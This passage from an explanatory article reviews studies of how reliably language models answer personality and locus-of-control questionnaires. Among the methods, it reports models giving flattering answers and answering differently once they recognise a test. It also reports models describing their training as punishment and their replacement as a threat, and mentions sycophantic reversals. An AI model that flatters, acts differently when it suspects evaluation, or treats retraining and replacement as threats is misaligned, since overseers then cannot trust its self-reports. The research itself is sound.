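Researchers often repeat a questionnaire without changing anything. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, for instance, describes an experiment that gave each model the 44-item BFI 20 times. Averaging the runs reduces the effect of random sampling. With the invented probabilities used earlier for "If I work hard, I will succeed", single answers at a temperature of 1 have a standard deviation of 0.84. An average of 20 answers then has a standard error of 0.84/√20, or about 0.19. (The standard error is the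 typical distance between such an average and the one that unlimited runs would give.)

Lowering the temperature makes the answers agree more but doesn't make them better evidence. Under greedy decoding, 20 runs just repeat the same answer 20 times. Close agreement between repeats also doesn't rule out large shifts: Jackson and colleagues found that three maths questions tripled Qwen3-30B's self-efficacy total, even though its repeated scores had agreed closely.

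Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a difference. If a model assigns 41 per cent probability to a rating of 3 and 40 per cent to a rating of 4, a harmless rewording may swap the two figures. The recorded answer then rises by a whole point, but the average computed from the probabilities rises by only 0.01.

Temperature affects the average rating as well as the spread. The same invented probabilities give an average of 3.43 at a temperature of 2, 3.68 at 1, 3.89 at 0.5 and 4 under greedy decoding. A researcher who tests one model at 0.5 and another at 1 could therefore find different averages even if the models have identical probabilities. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave six models a newer version of the BFI at varying temperatures and found significant differences on four of the five traits. Differences between temperatures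 can arise without any change in the model.

### Cronbach's alpha and what varies between the rows

Repeating a questionnaire does not reveal whether its items agree with one another. Researchers usually check that with Cronbach's alpha, as Serapio-García and colleagues did for their simulated characters. For k items:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the totals)

The variances describe differences between the rows of the data. Each row is one person in a study of people, but in a study of models the researcher has to decide what a row is, and the result depends heavily on that decision.

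The table shows invented ratings of three internal control items. In the first data set, each row comes from a different persona prompt, from a determined athlete to a resigned prisoner. The second has four runs of the default assistant, each in a fresh conversation, and the third has the same assistant under four wordings of the instructions.

| | Four personas | Four runs | Four wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
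| Row 1 | 5, 4, 5 | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Row 2 | 4, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 5 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Row 3 | 2, 3, 2 | 4, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Row 4 | 1, 1, 2 | 5, 5, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Sum of the item variances | 5.5 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Variance of the totals | 14.5 | 0.75 | 11.25 |
| Alpha | .93 | 0 | 1 |

For the personas, the first item's ratings are 5, 4, 2 and 1, which have a variance of 2.5. The other two items have variances of 1.5 each, so the three variances sum to 5.5. The totals are 14, 11, 7 and 4, with a variance of 14.5. Alpha is therefore 3/2 × (1 − 5.5/14.5), or .93. Personas that rate one item highly tend to rate the others highly too.

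The second column has an alpha of zero, as we would expect from independent runs, although the assistant answered every item with a 4 or a 5.

The perfect alpha in the third column is the most misleading of the three. The assistant's average falls from 5 to 2 depending on how the researcher phrases the instructions, which makes the score almost useless as a description of the assistant. This inconsistency across wordings also produces the high internal consistency, because each wording moves all three items together, and alpha is high when ratings move together, whatever the cause.

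Alpha also varies between groups of people, though usually less. The German BFI's nine conscientiousness items had an alpha of .83 among 3,003 people in *One Social Media Company to Rule Them All* and .76 in another sample in *Exploring Online and In-Store Purchase Willingness*. Alpha therefore depends on who answers a questionnaire as well as on the questionnaire itself.

The high figures in earlier sections therefore cannot be ranked against one another. Serapio-García and colleagues obtained theirs from prompted characters, while Li, Li and Wan obtained .995 from differences between models. Neither result shows how steadily one default assistant would answer, and a published alpha means little unless the researchers explain what each row of data represented.

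Scores can repeat even when alpha is low. *Becoming as Open‐Minded and Organized as My Classmates?* measured people's personalities with a short scale that had only two or three items per trait. The two halves of each trait's items correlated at only .33 to .62, yet earlier research had found the scale's retest reliability sufficient. Someone can give the same answers every year even if the items cover different parts of a broad trait.

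### GPT-3.5 under 2,500 prompts

Early studies of models' personality scores reached opposite conclusions. Gupta and colleagues (2023) found that scores depended on the prompt and on the order of the options, which suggested that the models had no stable personality to measure. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, called the reliability of GPT-3.5 Turbo satisfactory. The models in both studies are now outdated, but the disagreement shows how much a verdict on reliability depends on the standard of comparison.

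Huang and colleagues gave the 44-item BFI to four models at temperature zero. They used five sets of instructions, including all three that Gupta and colleagues had tested, so the choice of instructions alone can't explain the disagreement. They combined these with five phrasings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of option label (such as "1, 2" or "A, B") and two option orders, which gave 2,500 settings. In each setting, they also shuffled the items and presented 17 to 27 at a time.

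Huang and colleagues found that most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's results fell close together. They compared the average for each instruction, language or other choice with the average for the rest, and the two differed by more than 0.15 points in only 7 of 135 comparisons. Across all settings, the standard deviation for each trait was 0.3 or 0.4, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people. The researchers concluded that the model was consistent.

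The comparison with people is too generous, because the human figure describes differences between individuals. The fair comparison is with one person who answers repeatedly. Psychologists estimate that person's spread as:

SD × √(1 − r)

Here SD is the standard deviation between people and r is the retest reliability. With an SD of 0.7 and an illustrative r of .80, the result is about 0.31, almost the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo's spread. The model's scores were therefore about as steady as a person's might be under easier conditions, since people aren't retested in ten languages. This is respectable but weaker than the original comparison suggests.

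The averages differ only slightly, but single settings differ more. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4, two settings picked at random will differ by about 0.3 to 0.5 points on average. A study that uses just one prompt has picked one such setting. A change of prompt could therefore alter the score, as Gupta and colleagues claim, even if the scores stay within one region of the scale, as Huang and colleagues claim.

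In 77 settings, about 3 per cent, the scores were far from the rest. Nearly all of these settings combined numbered options, a descending order (where 1 means strong agreement) and either Arabic or Chinese. Huang and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 Turbo was worse at interpreting the options in these languages. If it defaulted to treating 1 as disagreement, an answer of 5 meant as strong agreement would be scored as strong disagreement. A researcher who varied one feature at a time, starting from an English prompt in ascending order, would never have tested this combination.

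Huang and colleagues took these results as evidence of internal consistency, but the results show only that average scores changed little from prompt to prompt, not whether the items measuring a trait agree with each other. The invented assistant with an alpha of zero would also have passed this test.

### Another day and another version

A delay between two tests has a different purpose for a model than for a person. A person's mood or memory may change in three weeks, so a retest shows whether their score stays the same despite such changes. A model's parameters stay the same until its developer changes them. If a researcher downloads a model and runs it with the same software and prompt, a second run the next day shows nothing more than an immediate one would. With a commercial chatbot, the delay can reveal a change that the developer did not announce, such as a new system prompt.

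Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, tested seven models twice and described the models' stability over time as limited. Llama 3 and GPT-4o gave more consistent results than GPT-4 and Gemini, according to Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?*. Llama 3's parameters are public, so researchers can make sure they test the same model both times. With the other three, a changed score might come from an update, random variation or both.

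The most recent study of this kind, *Chatbots with personality?* from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, appeared in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026. Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff compared seven models with 70 people, using German questionnaires on the Big Five and self-esteem as well as open questions. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2, Gemini 2.5, Phi-3 and Orca 2. The researchers questioned each model ten times and concluded that the models attribute "fairly stable personality profiles" to themselves.

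When the researchers repeated the test after one day, the Big Five results correlated at .88, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟*. The researchers considered this comparable to typical values for people. However, Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) describes the next-day test as covering one chatbot. A retest correlation for people normally shows whether those who scored higher than others the first time do so again. With only one chatbot, there are no others to rank it against, so the correlation must have been calculated across something else, such as its scores on different traits or its answers to different items.

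A correlation across traits can be high simply because two profiles have the same general shape. Suppose one assistant scores 4.2 on openness, 4.5 on conscientiousness, 3.4 on extraversion, 4.6 on agreeableness and 1.8 on neuroticism, and a second scores 3.9, 4.1, 3.7, 4.4 and 2.2. These invented profiles correlate at .98, although they belong to different assistants, because both are high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism. If the .88 is a correlation of this kind, it shows that the chatbot kept the general shape of its profile, which most assistants may share, but not that a retest could be used to distinguish this chatbot from another.

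*Scientific Reports* published the study after most of the seven models had been replaced, and the researchers limit their findings to the tested models, prompts and settings. The results are good evidence that a chatbot can describe itself similarly on consecutive days, but they are little evidence about the same developer's next model.

There is little evidence on that last question. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo every two weeks from mid-September 2023 to late January 2024, a period in which OpenAI replaced one version of the model with another. They found no significant change in its average scores. This is reassuring about one update, but failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than showing that two versions are equivalent. To show equivalence, a researcher would have to decide in advance how large a difference matters, say 0.2 points, and then collect enough answers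 to rule out a difference that large.

When scores change after an update, testing the old and new versions in the same week with the same prompts helps to find the reason. If the old version still gets its old score, the procedure has probably stayed the same and the versions differ. If the old version's score has changed too, something in the prompt, software or scoring must have changed. Developers eventually withdraw old models, so researchers should run this comparison while both versions are available.

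### Another language

Several studies have found that giving a model the same questionnaire in another language produces a different profile. Digital Trends' *New study finds chatbots exhibit different personality traits across languages* describes one in which researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave a 60-item version of the BFI to five chatbots, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They ran it 30 times in each language. The chatbots' answers were generally stable within a language, but Gemini 2.0 Flash described itself as more conscientious and less prone to negative emotion in Mandarin than in English.

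With so many runs, even tiny differences can be statistically significant. If a model's score has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs (an invented figure), 30 runs in each language are enough to make a difference of about 0.05 points significant. Such a small difference is unlikely to matter in practice, so researchers should report how large the differences are and compare them with those caused by rewording the items within one language.

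The effect of a questionnaire's language is also hard to separate from the effect of its translation. Huang and colleagues found that Google Translate had turned the Korean option for agreeing a little into one that meant hardly agreeing. An error like this changes the score even if the language itself has no effect on the model's answers. The Chinese study could not separate the effect of language from the effects of the models' training data, their design or their interpretation of the translated statements.

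The Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *A study has shown that ChatGPT displays different "personalities"* describes an attempt to get around the problem. Researchers had GPT-4o answer the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire, another established human scale, in six languages, and its answers varied significantly. They also had it answer in English as a native speaker from each of five countries, including Ireland and Australia. The profiles matched national stereotypes, even though no translation was involved. The researchers concluded that cultural associations explained part of the difference between languages.

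The second experiment shows that GPT-4o can portray national stereotypes when a prompt names a nationality, but not that a questionnaire in Turkish triggers the same portrayal when the prompt names none. A stronger check would have several translators independently translate the same items. If the Turkish versions gave similar scores, and those scores differed from the scores for several English wordings, a translation error would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

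### After a long conversation

Unlike most people taking a personality test, a model tested during a long conversation has a transcript of that conversation in its context. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) varied conversation history in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, one of the broadest reliability studies so far. They also varied the order and wording of the questions, the persona and whether the model reasoned before answering. They collected more than two million responses from 25 open models with between 1 and 685 billion parameters, using the BFI, the SD-3 and questionnaires adapted for models, and found the measurements persistently unstable.

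That seems to contradict Contreras (2026), *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, which starts from stable self-reports, and *The Personality Illusion*, which found that instruction tuning stabilises them. The studies can all be right if "stable" refers to different kinds of change. A model's average score may stay much the same over repeated runs in fresh conversations but shift after fifty messages about a failed project.

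To measure such drift, a researcher can save a conversation at several points, for example after 0, 20 and 100 messages, and ask each questionnaire item in a separate copy of the saved conversation. Giving the questionnaire several times in the original conversation would be simpler, but the model could repeat its earlier ratings, which would make the scores look more stable than they are.

The researcher also needs a control conversation to learn what caused the drift. Suppose an agent's internal score falls from 4.0 to 3.2 after 100 messages in which most of its attempts fail. If the score also falls, to 3.3, after 100 messages of successful work, the length of the conversation probably explains most of the drop. If it stays at 4.0 after the successful work, the failures are the more likely cause. Even then, the lower score might be a reasonable response to the difficulty of these particular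 tasks rather than a general change in the model's answers about control.

Written reasoning can make ratings vary even when each run starts a new conversation. If a model interprets "effort" differently from run to run, it may answer 1 half the time and 5 the other half. The average is then 3, a rating the model never gave. Researchers should look at the individual ratings as well as the average, and read some of the reasoning when the ratings form two groups.

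### A minimum check

A researcher with a limited budget has to choose between more runs of one prompt and more versions of the prompt. Some arithmetic shows why the second is usually better. Let σ_w be the standard deviation that comes from changing the wording and σ_r the standard deviation between runs with one wording. With W wordings and R runs of each, the standard error of the overall average is:

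SE = √(σ_w²/W + σ_r²/(W × R))

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 across wordings and 0.4 across runs of the same wording. With 100 runs of the questionnaire, using one wording gives a standard error of 0.30, while using ten wordings with ten runs each gives 0.10. More runs of a single wording reduce only the error from variation between runs, so even a million runs would leave the standard error at 0.30.

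Testing the adapted IE-4 with ten wordings and ten runs of each would take 800 conversations, 100 for each of the eight statements. The wordings should vary both the instructions and the items, and half of the prompts should list the options in reverse order. A person should check that the new items keep their meaning, because a model asked for paraphrases may change "often" to "sometimes". Some combinations of changes should be tested separately, given the outliers in GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores.

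A study should report the exact model version, the dates, the temperature and whether the model reasoned before answering. It should also report the spread between wordings and the spread between runs separately, because a combined figure doesn't show which one is large. The minimum set of checks should include other languages and long conversations only if the study's claim extends to them. For example, a company that wants to describe how its assistant behaves with customers over a whole working day would need to test long conversations, but a study of first responses would not.

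The precision a score needs depends on the comparison. If two assistants' scores each have a standard error of 0.10, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.14, so a gap smaller than about 0.3 points could easily come from the choice of wordings and chance. Giving both assistants the same ten wordings and comparing their scores on each one can reveal smaller gaps, if each wording shifts both scores in the same direction.

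## Checking whether answers reflect a trait or a habit of answering

Repeated runs and rewordings can show that an assistant's internal control score is steady, but not why. Its answers may reflect an expectation that its actions matter. But the score could be just as steady if the assistant agreed with almost any statement, chose whatever answer looked best, or recognised the questionnaire and gave a typical response to it. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs questions that the assistant would answer differently depending on which explanation is true.

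### Agreeing with everything

Suppose a model rates all four items of the original IE-4 at 4 out of 5. Its internal score is 4.0, close to the German average of 4.02, which suggests a belief in personal control typical of German adults. Its external score is also 4.0, which suggests a strong belief in fate and the influence of others. A researcher who follows Rotter and wants a single number might reverse the external score (6 − 4 = 2) and average it with the internal score, which gives 3, the midpoint of the scale. The same ratings look internal, external or moderate depending on the scoring, and they may only reflect a habit of answering 4 regardless of an item's content.

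These ratings alone don't prove that the model has a habit of agreeing, because someone can believe that both effort and fate matter. A better test is to pair a statement with its reverse. If the model also gives a 4 to "Working hard makes little difference to whether I succeed", it has agreed with both a statement and its denial.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the trait from the habit with a simple formula for a single rating:

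x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the rating, m is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the trait. The value of k is 1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one, so the trait moves their ratings in opposite directions. The response bias b moves both in the same direction, and ε is random variation. If F is the average rating of the ordinary items and R the average rating of the reversed ones, the estimates are:

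θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

A model that answers 4 to everything has a trait estimate of 3, which shows no belief either way, and a bias of 1, which means it rates every item one point too high. The invented assistant with tools gave ratings of 4.4 and 1.8 on the item about checking its work, for a bias of only 0.1. On the item about other people, it gave ratings of 3.8 and 3.4, for a bias of 0.6.

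Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found a clear tendency to agree in three older models. Their measure of this tendency, which equals twice b, averages close to zero in people but was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Even GPT-4 scored higher than 89 per cent of the roughly one million people in the comparison data.

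Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-5.4 and several Claude models, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed more with ordinary neuroticism items, such as "I worry about things", tended to agree less with reversed ones, such as "I keep my cool". The correlation between their average agreement with each type was −.82. Among models it was +.68, so a model that agreed more with the worried statements usually agreed more with the calm ones too.

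If ρ is this correlation, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between respondents, and the trait accounts for the rest. For neuroticism, the share due to bias is 9 per cent for people and 84 per cent for models. Across the five traits, it ranged from 9 to 16 per cent for people and from 81 to 90 per cent for models.

Acquiescence is only part of this bias, because some models tended to disagree. Meyer and colleagues argue that training models to please users can't easily explain a bias that runs in both directions. Five models gave the same number for all 300 items, but the correlations stayed positive when the researchers excluded those models.

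These percentages describe differences between models, not the share of any one model's score that is bias. They come from a mixed group of models, and about half of the 46 open ones had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer. The ten commercial models were less biased. Their typical bias matched people's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice people's on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for a separate estimate, so the study can't show how much of the difference between two leading assistants is bias.

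The bias also affects how to interpret Cronbach's alpha. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 personality and risk-taking scales and tasks that had different shares of reversed items. Alpha across the models was between .85 and .96 when few or no items were reversed, but fell to around zero or below when half were. The original IE-4 has no reversed items, so a high alpha across models could come entirely from differences in how readily they agree with statements.

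Choice tasks have the same problem. If the risky option in a lottery task always has the label B, a model that tends to pick B looks like a risk-taker.

### Whether items group as they do in people

If answers reflect several traits, the items about each trait should form a group, and factor analysis tests whether they do. It starts with the correlations between every pair of items across all respondents, then estimates a small number of factors, unobserved quantities that could have produced those correlations. Each item has a loading on each factor, which is roughly its correlation with that factor. If two items load at .8 and .7 on the same factor and nothing else connects them, they should correlate at .8 × .7, or .56.

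In an exploratory analysis, the data determine the groups, and the researcher then reads the items in each group to decide what the factor might be. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher fixes the groups in advance and checks how closely the predicted correlations match the real ones.

Comparing models with people also requires measurement invariance. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) defines this formally as F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), where X is the answers, ξ is the trait, g is the group (people or models) and F is the distribution of the answers. People and models with the same level of the trait should be equally likely to give any particular answer. Researchers test the three levels of invariance described earlier in order, and if the items don't cluster the same way in people and models, there is no point in testing the later levels.

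Sühr and colleagues gave the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the BFI, to three models, each answering as 100 different personas. (Some papers cite an earlier version of this study, with Dorner as first author.) People's answers to the BFI-2 form five clear groups, but none of the models' answers did. Only GPT-4's answers showed some separation between ordinary and reversed items.

The table shows the results when each persona answered all the items in one conversation. Fit is the comparative fit index, which has a maximum of 1. Researchers usually want it to be at least .95.

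| Respondents | Alpha | Fit, one factor per trait | Fit, three parts per trait | Fit, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | .94 | .49 | .61 | .32 |
| GPT-3.5 | .72 | .74 | .39 | .36 |
| GPT-4 | .92 | .78 | .55 | .58 |
| People | .87 | .79 | .90 | .71 |

Llama 2 has the highest alpha and the worst fit in two of the three columns. Alpha is meaningful only if the items share one factor, and the fit figures suggest that they do not for Llama 2.

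The human data also fall below .95 (the .71 comes from a different Big Five questionnaire), so a low figure alone doesn't distinguish models from people. Dividing each trait into three narrower parts, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion, makes the difference clearer. It raised the fit for people from .79 to .90 but lowered it for GPT-4 from .78 to .55.

Serapio-García and colleagues had found much better results for some models that answered as personas. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the IPIP-NEO's 300 items may have helped, or that the PaLM models were better at portraying a range of people.

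In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) used no personas. They collected about 400 answers to each of two questionnaires from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and compared them with answers from 365 British adults. On the HEXACO-60, which measures six personality traits, the items grouped roughly as expected in the human data. The groups for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were mostly arbitrary, and in both models the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made the analysis impossible for that model.

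Average scores alone would not have revealed these problems. On the second questionnaire, about dark personality traits, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for sadistic cruelty rose with its scores for honesty and humility (a correlation of .40), while in people the correlation was −.33. The model's cruelty scores are therefore unlikely to measure human sadism, although their average was higher than people's and might have suggested a dangerous model.

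However, the respondents in this study were repeated runs of one model at different temperatures, while the six groups describe how people differ from one another. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes a model is like a population rather than an individual. The absence of these groups is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has traits. The factor of reverse-scored items is more informative about the questionnaire, because runs that differed only in how readily the model agreed would produce such a factor.

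### Looking good

Reversed items don't detect a respondent who wants to look good. Such a respondent agrees with "I keep my cool" and disagrees with "I worry about things", just as a calm respondent does. The formula of Meyer and colleagues counts this bias as part of the trait. The bias matters for control beliefs because the internal answer is often more flattering. In the British IE-4 data, people who exaggerated their good qualities tended to score higher on internal control.

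Psychologists sometimes measure the wish to look good with a separate questionnaire. Malberg and colleagues describe the Marlowe-Crowne scale, which includes statements such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Few people can truthfully agree with many such statements, so a high total suggests that the respondent is describing an idealized self. The scale is harder to interpret for an AI assistant, because the assistant may actually admit a mistake whenever a user points one out.

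*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha et al., 2024) tested for social desirability bias by giving a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that are now outdated. As a model saw more of the items, and so had more reason to infer that it was taking a personality test, its scores moved towards the socially desirable end of each trait. The number of items may also matter because a model that starts with flattering answers may continue with them to stay consistent. A researcher could check this by showing the same number of items but fixing the earlier answers at random.

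*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine newer models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model answered as 50 personas with known Big Five profiles, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. For each model and trait, the researchers divided the average change in score by the standard deviation of the changes. When the models rated single statements, scores shifted significantly in the desirable direction in all 45 combinations of model and trait.

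Okada and colleagues then paired almost equally desirable statements about different traits and asked which described the persona better. Choosing the nicer statement could no longer improve an unflattering persona's profile. Only 4 of the 45 comparisons still showed a significant shift. The paired version recovered the personas' intended profiles somewhat less accurately, which may be partly because it collected only 30 answers per persona, compared with 60 ratings.

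Rotter's questionnaire has respondents choose between two statements, but forced choice doesn't help if the internal statement sounds better. A locus of control questionnaire for assistants could pair "I complete tasks by checking my work" with an equally attractive external statement, such as "I complete tasks because users give me clear instructions".

The experiment shows that models can easily fake answers on current rating scales when told to. It doesn't show how much a default assistant skews its answers to look good without being told. To find out, a researcher could give the assistant both the ratings and the matched pairs with neutral instructions. If it scored much more internal on the ratings than on the pairs, social desirability would be a likely reason.

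### Recognising the test

A model can also recognise a questionnaire, because the items and their scoring may have been in its training text. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) found that models answered very differently when given a whole questionnaire than when given one item at a time. In their procedure, PsAIch, a model plays the client in psychotherapy. It first answers open questions about its past, relationships and failures, and then completes mostly clinical questionnaires.

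The table shows scores on two of them. The GAD-7 measures anxiety on a scale from 0 to 21. In people, a score of 10 or more counts as moderate anxiety and 15 or more as severe. Scores on the Penn State Worry Questionnaire range from 16 to 80.

| Model and setting | Anxiety, one item at a time | Anxiety, whole questionnaire | Worry, one item at a time | Worry, whole questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
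| ChatGPT, Extended Thinking | 12 | 0 | 80 | 16 |
| ChatGPT, Standard | 7 | 0 | 47 | 16 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 | 27 | 16 |
| Grok 4 Fast Beta | 7 | 7 | 51 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 | 76 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 | 49 | 76 |

Khadangi and colleagues report that ChatGPT and Grok often recognised a questionnaire when shown all of it at once, and then gave mostly healthy answers. With Extended Thinking, ChatGPT went from the highest possible worry score to the lowest. Gemini often recognised the questionnaire too, but its scores stayed high or rose, so recognising a test doesn't always lead a model to give healthy answers. Claude repeatedly declined to play the client and redirected concern to the user.

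The model's answers to single questions also depend on the kind of conversation, which counts against treating them as its real state, hidden once it notices the test. In another experiment in the same study, the researchers ran 100 sessions in which they always asked the GAD-7 one question at a time and changed only the therapist's manner. Anxiety scores were moderate or severe in 80 per cent of sessions with a warm therapist and 96 per cent of those in the style of cognitive therapy. No session reached that range when the therapist was neutral or emphasised boundaries. The high scores are therefore no better evidence of a lasting trait than the low ones.

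Some themes in the models' writing were more stable than their scores. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini kept describing their training as punishment and their replacement as a threat. In 200 sessions that varied the conversation history, removing that history made little difference overall to how often such themes appeared. Khadangi and colleagues interpret the themes as a stable pattern in the output and do not claim that the models suffer.

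Recent frontier models often voice suspicion of being tested, so removing a questionnaire's title and instructions may not be enough to disguise it.

For locus of control, a researcher could compare a model's answers to the whole published IE-4, to its items in separate conversations, and to new items with the same meaning. If internal scores are high only when the published items appear together, the model has probably recognised the scale. If they are also high for new items in separate conversations, recognition is a less likely explanation, though the model could still be choosing the more flattering answer.

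### What wording alone can predict

It would be only limited evidence of human-like traits if a model's answers grouped in a factor analysis just as people's do, because the wording of the items already contains much of that pattern.

In *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs*, Ravenda, Preti and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn each questionnaire item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They then compared how similar each pair of embeddings was with how strongly people's answers to the two items correlated. The human data came from 39,775 people who took a 42-item questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress, and about a million who took a 50-item Big Five questionnaire.

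One of OpenAI's embedding models gave the best results on the first questionnaire, where the similarity of two items correlated at .77 with how strongly people's answers to them were linked. For the Big Five, the correlation was .67, averaged over the five traits. For each item, the researchers also identified the other item whose answers were most strongly linked to its own. That other item was among the three most similar in meaning for 95 per cent of the items on the first questionnaire and 82 per cent of the Big Five items. These predictions used only the text of the items.

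We should partly expect this. "I felt I was close to panic" is similar in meaning to a statement about being in situations that cause anxiety, and people who have experienced one have often experienced the other. Liu (2026), in *What are we really measuring?*, argues that many scales may measure associations between words rather than psychological states. But Liu accepts that a link between meaning and answers doesn't make a scale invalid, since items have to use words. The concern is with scales that predict nothing beyond what their wording predicts. The embedding models' training text may also have included psychological research, so their predictions may draw on more than the ordinary meaning of the items.

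For people, we have evidence beyond the answers themselves that questionnaires measure more than language, such as the finding that smokers with more internal scores were more successful at quitting. A language model is trained mainly on which words and statements go together. If it plays a persona who agrees that hard work leads to success, it can predict that the persona will probably reject the idea that effort is useless. Its answers will then group together like a person's, whether or not anything in the model resembles a belief about control.

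Wording predicts which answers correlate, but not how high a particular respondent scores, so it can't explain why one assistant consistently gives more internal answers than another. That difference could come from a trait, the bias that Meyer and colleagues measured, or training in how the assistant describes itself.

### The case for valid structure

Some researchers have found that models' answers are valid. *MindShift* adapted the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical questionnaire with built-in checks for invalid answers. One check flags respondents who answer "true" to contradictory statements, and another flags those who answer similar statements inconsistently. The Lie and Defensiveness scales flag people who claim unlikely virtues or deny ordinary problems.

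The checks led the researchers to exclude Falcon-7B Instruct, which answered "true" to 96 per cent of the statements. Models that answered too inconsistently also had less trustworthy alphas. Most of the others had alphas of around .8, similar to those in people. The researchers then added descriptions such as "I feel like I have severe depression" to the models' personas. In large instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2 and Llama 3, strong descriptions of this kind moved scores on the matching scale in the expected direction 98 to 100 per cent of the time.

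These results are good evidence that the remaining models did more than agree with everything or answer at random. The evidence about flattery is weaker because *MindShift* standardised its scores on a population of models:

T = 50 + 10 × (x − μ)/σ

Here x is the raw score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across 41 language models. Llama 2 7B Chat had a Lie score of 67, which is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. A score of 50 means only that a model is average among these models, so if most of them claim unlikely virtues, a model that does so to the usual extent will pass.

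The built-in checks also can't rule out that the models inferred their answers from the meaning of the words. The description for severe depression continues "I am always brooding, prone to tears", so a model can easily work out how the persona would answer a statement about crying. As with the personas of Serapio-García and colleagues, the shifts are not evidence about the default assistant.

*MindShift* includes some evidence from outside the questionnaire. Models with higher Defensiveness scores gave longer answers to two sets of reasoning questions, with correlations of .74 and .81. Training could explain both the higher scores and the longer answers, because a model trained as a careful assistant may deny faults and also explain its answers at length. The researchers also examined many scales, so a few strong correlations could appear by chance.

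Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics: Evaluating the Psychological Reasoning of Large Language Models*, also defend the use of human questionnaires. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3 a 13-item survey about product recommendations on Amazon. Its three parts covered how useful the recommendations are, how easy they are to use, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying. The models generally met the researchers' criteria for validity, although Llama 2 fell short on convergent validity.

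Li, Lin and colleagues varied the answers by choosing the first one in each survey at random and having the model continue from there. If that answer is 7 out of 7 for usefulness, the respondent looks like a satisfied customer, and the model can fill in the rest to match. All 13 statements are also favourable to the recommendations or to Amazon, so a tendency to agree would raise every rating. That tendency can't explain why the survey's three parts were distinguishable from one another, but their wording can, since statements about ease of use resemble each other more than they resemble statements about buying.

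Sühr and colleagues tried nearly the same method on the BFI-2. They fixed the model's first answer, had it complete the other 59 items, and found no clear grouping by trait. The two results don't contradict each other, because the BFI-2 is longer and covers five broad traits. It also contains reversed items, which may be why a method that worked on 13 favourable statements failed there.

The best evidence for valid structure therefore comes from models that have a character or a first answer to stay consistent with, but this consistency may not extend to their behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that persona prompts made models' self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not make their behaviour match those reports.

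## Checking whether self-descriptions predict behaviour

A model that describes itself as cautious may still take large risks. Researchers can check for such gaps in two ways. They can compare models to see whether those that rate themselves as more cautious take fewer risks, which is what someone choosing between two assistants needs to know. They can also test one model many times under slightly different settings, to see whether it takes fewer risks in the settings where it rates itself as more cautious. Self-ratings can predict differences between models even when they don't predict changes within a single model.

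### Big Five scores and four tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues took the second approach in *The Personality Illusion*. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. The models also did four tasks. In a card game, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, some of which carried a penalty. In a word-sorting task, they matched social groups with good and bad words, which can reveal stereotyping. In the third task, they answered factual questions and rated their confidence twice. The researchers measured honesty by how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy and whether it stayed the same. Finally, the models judged moral dilemmas, first alone and then after a user stated the opposite view. Changing an answer to match the user counted as sycophancy.

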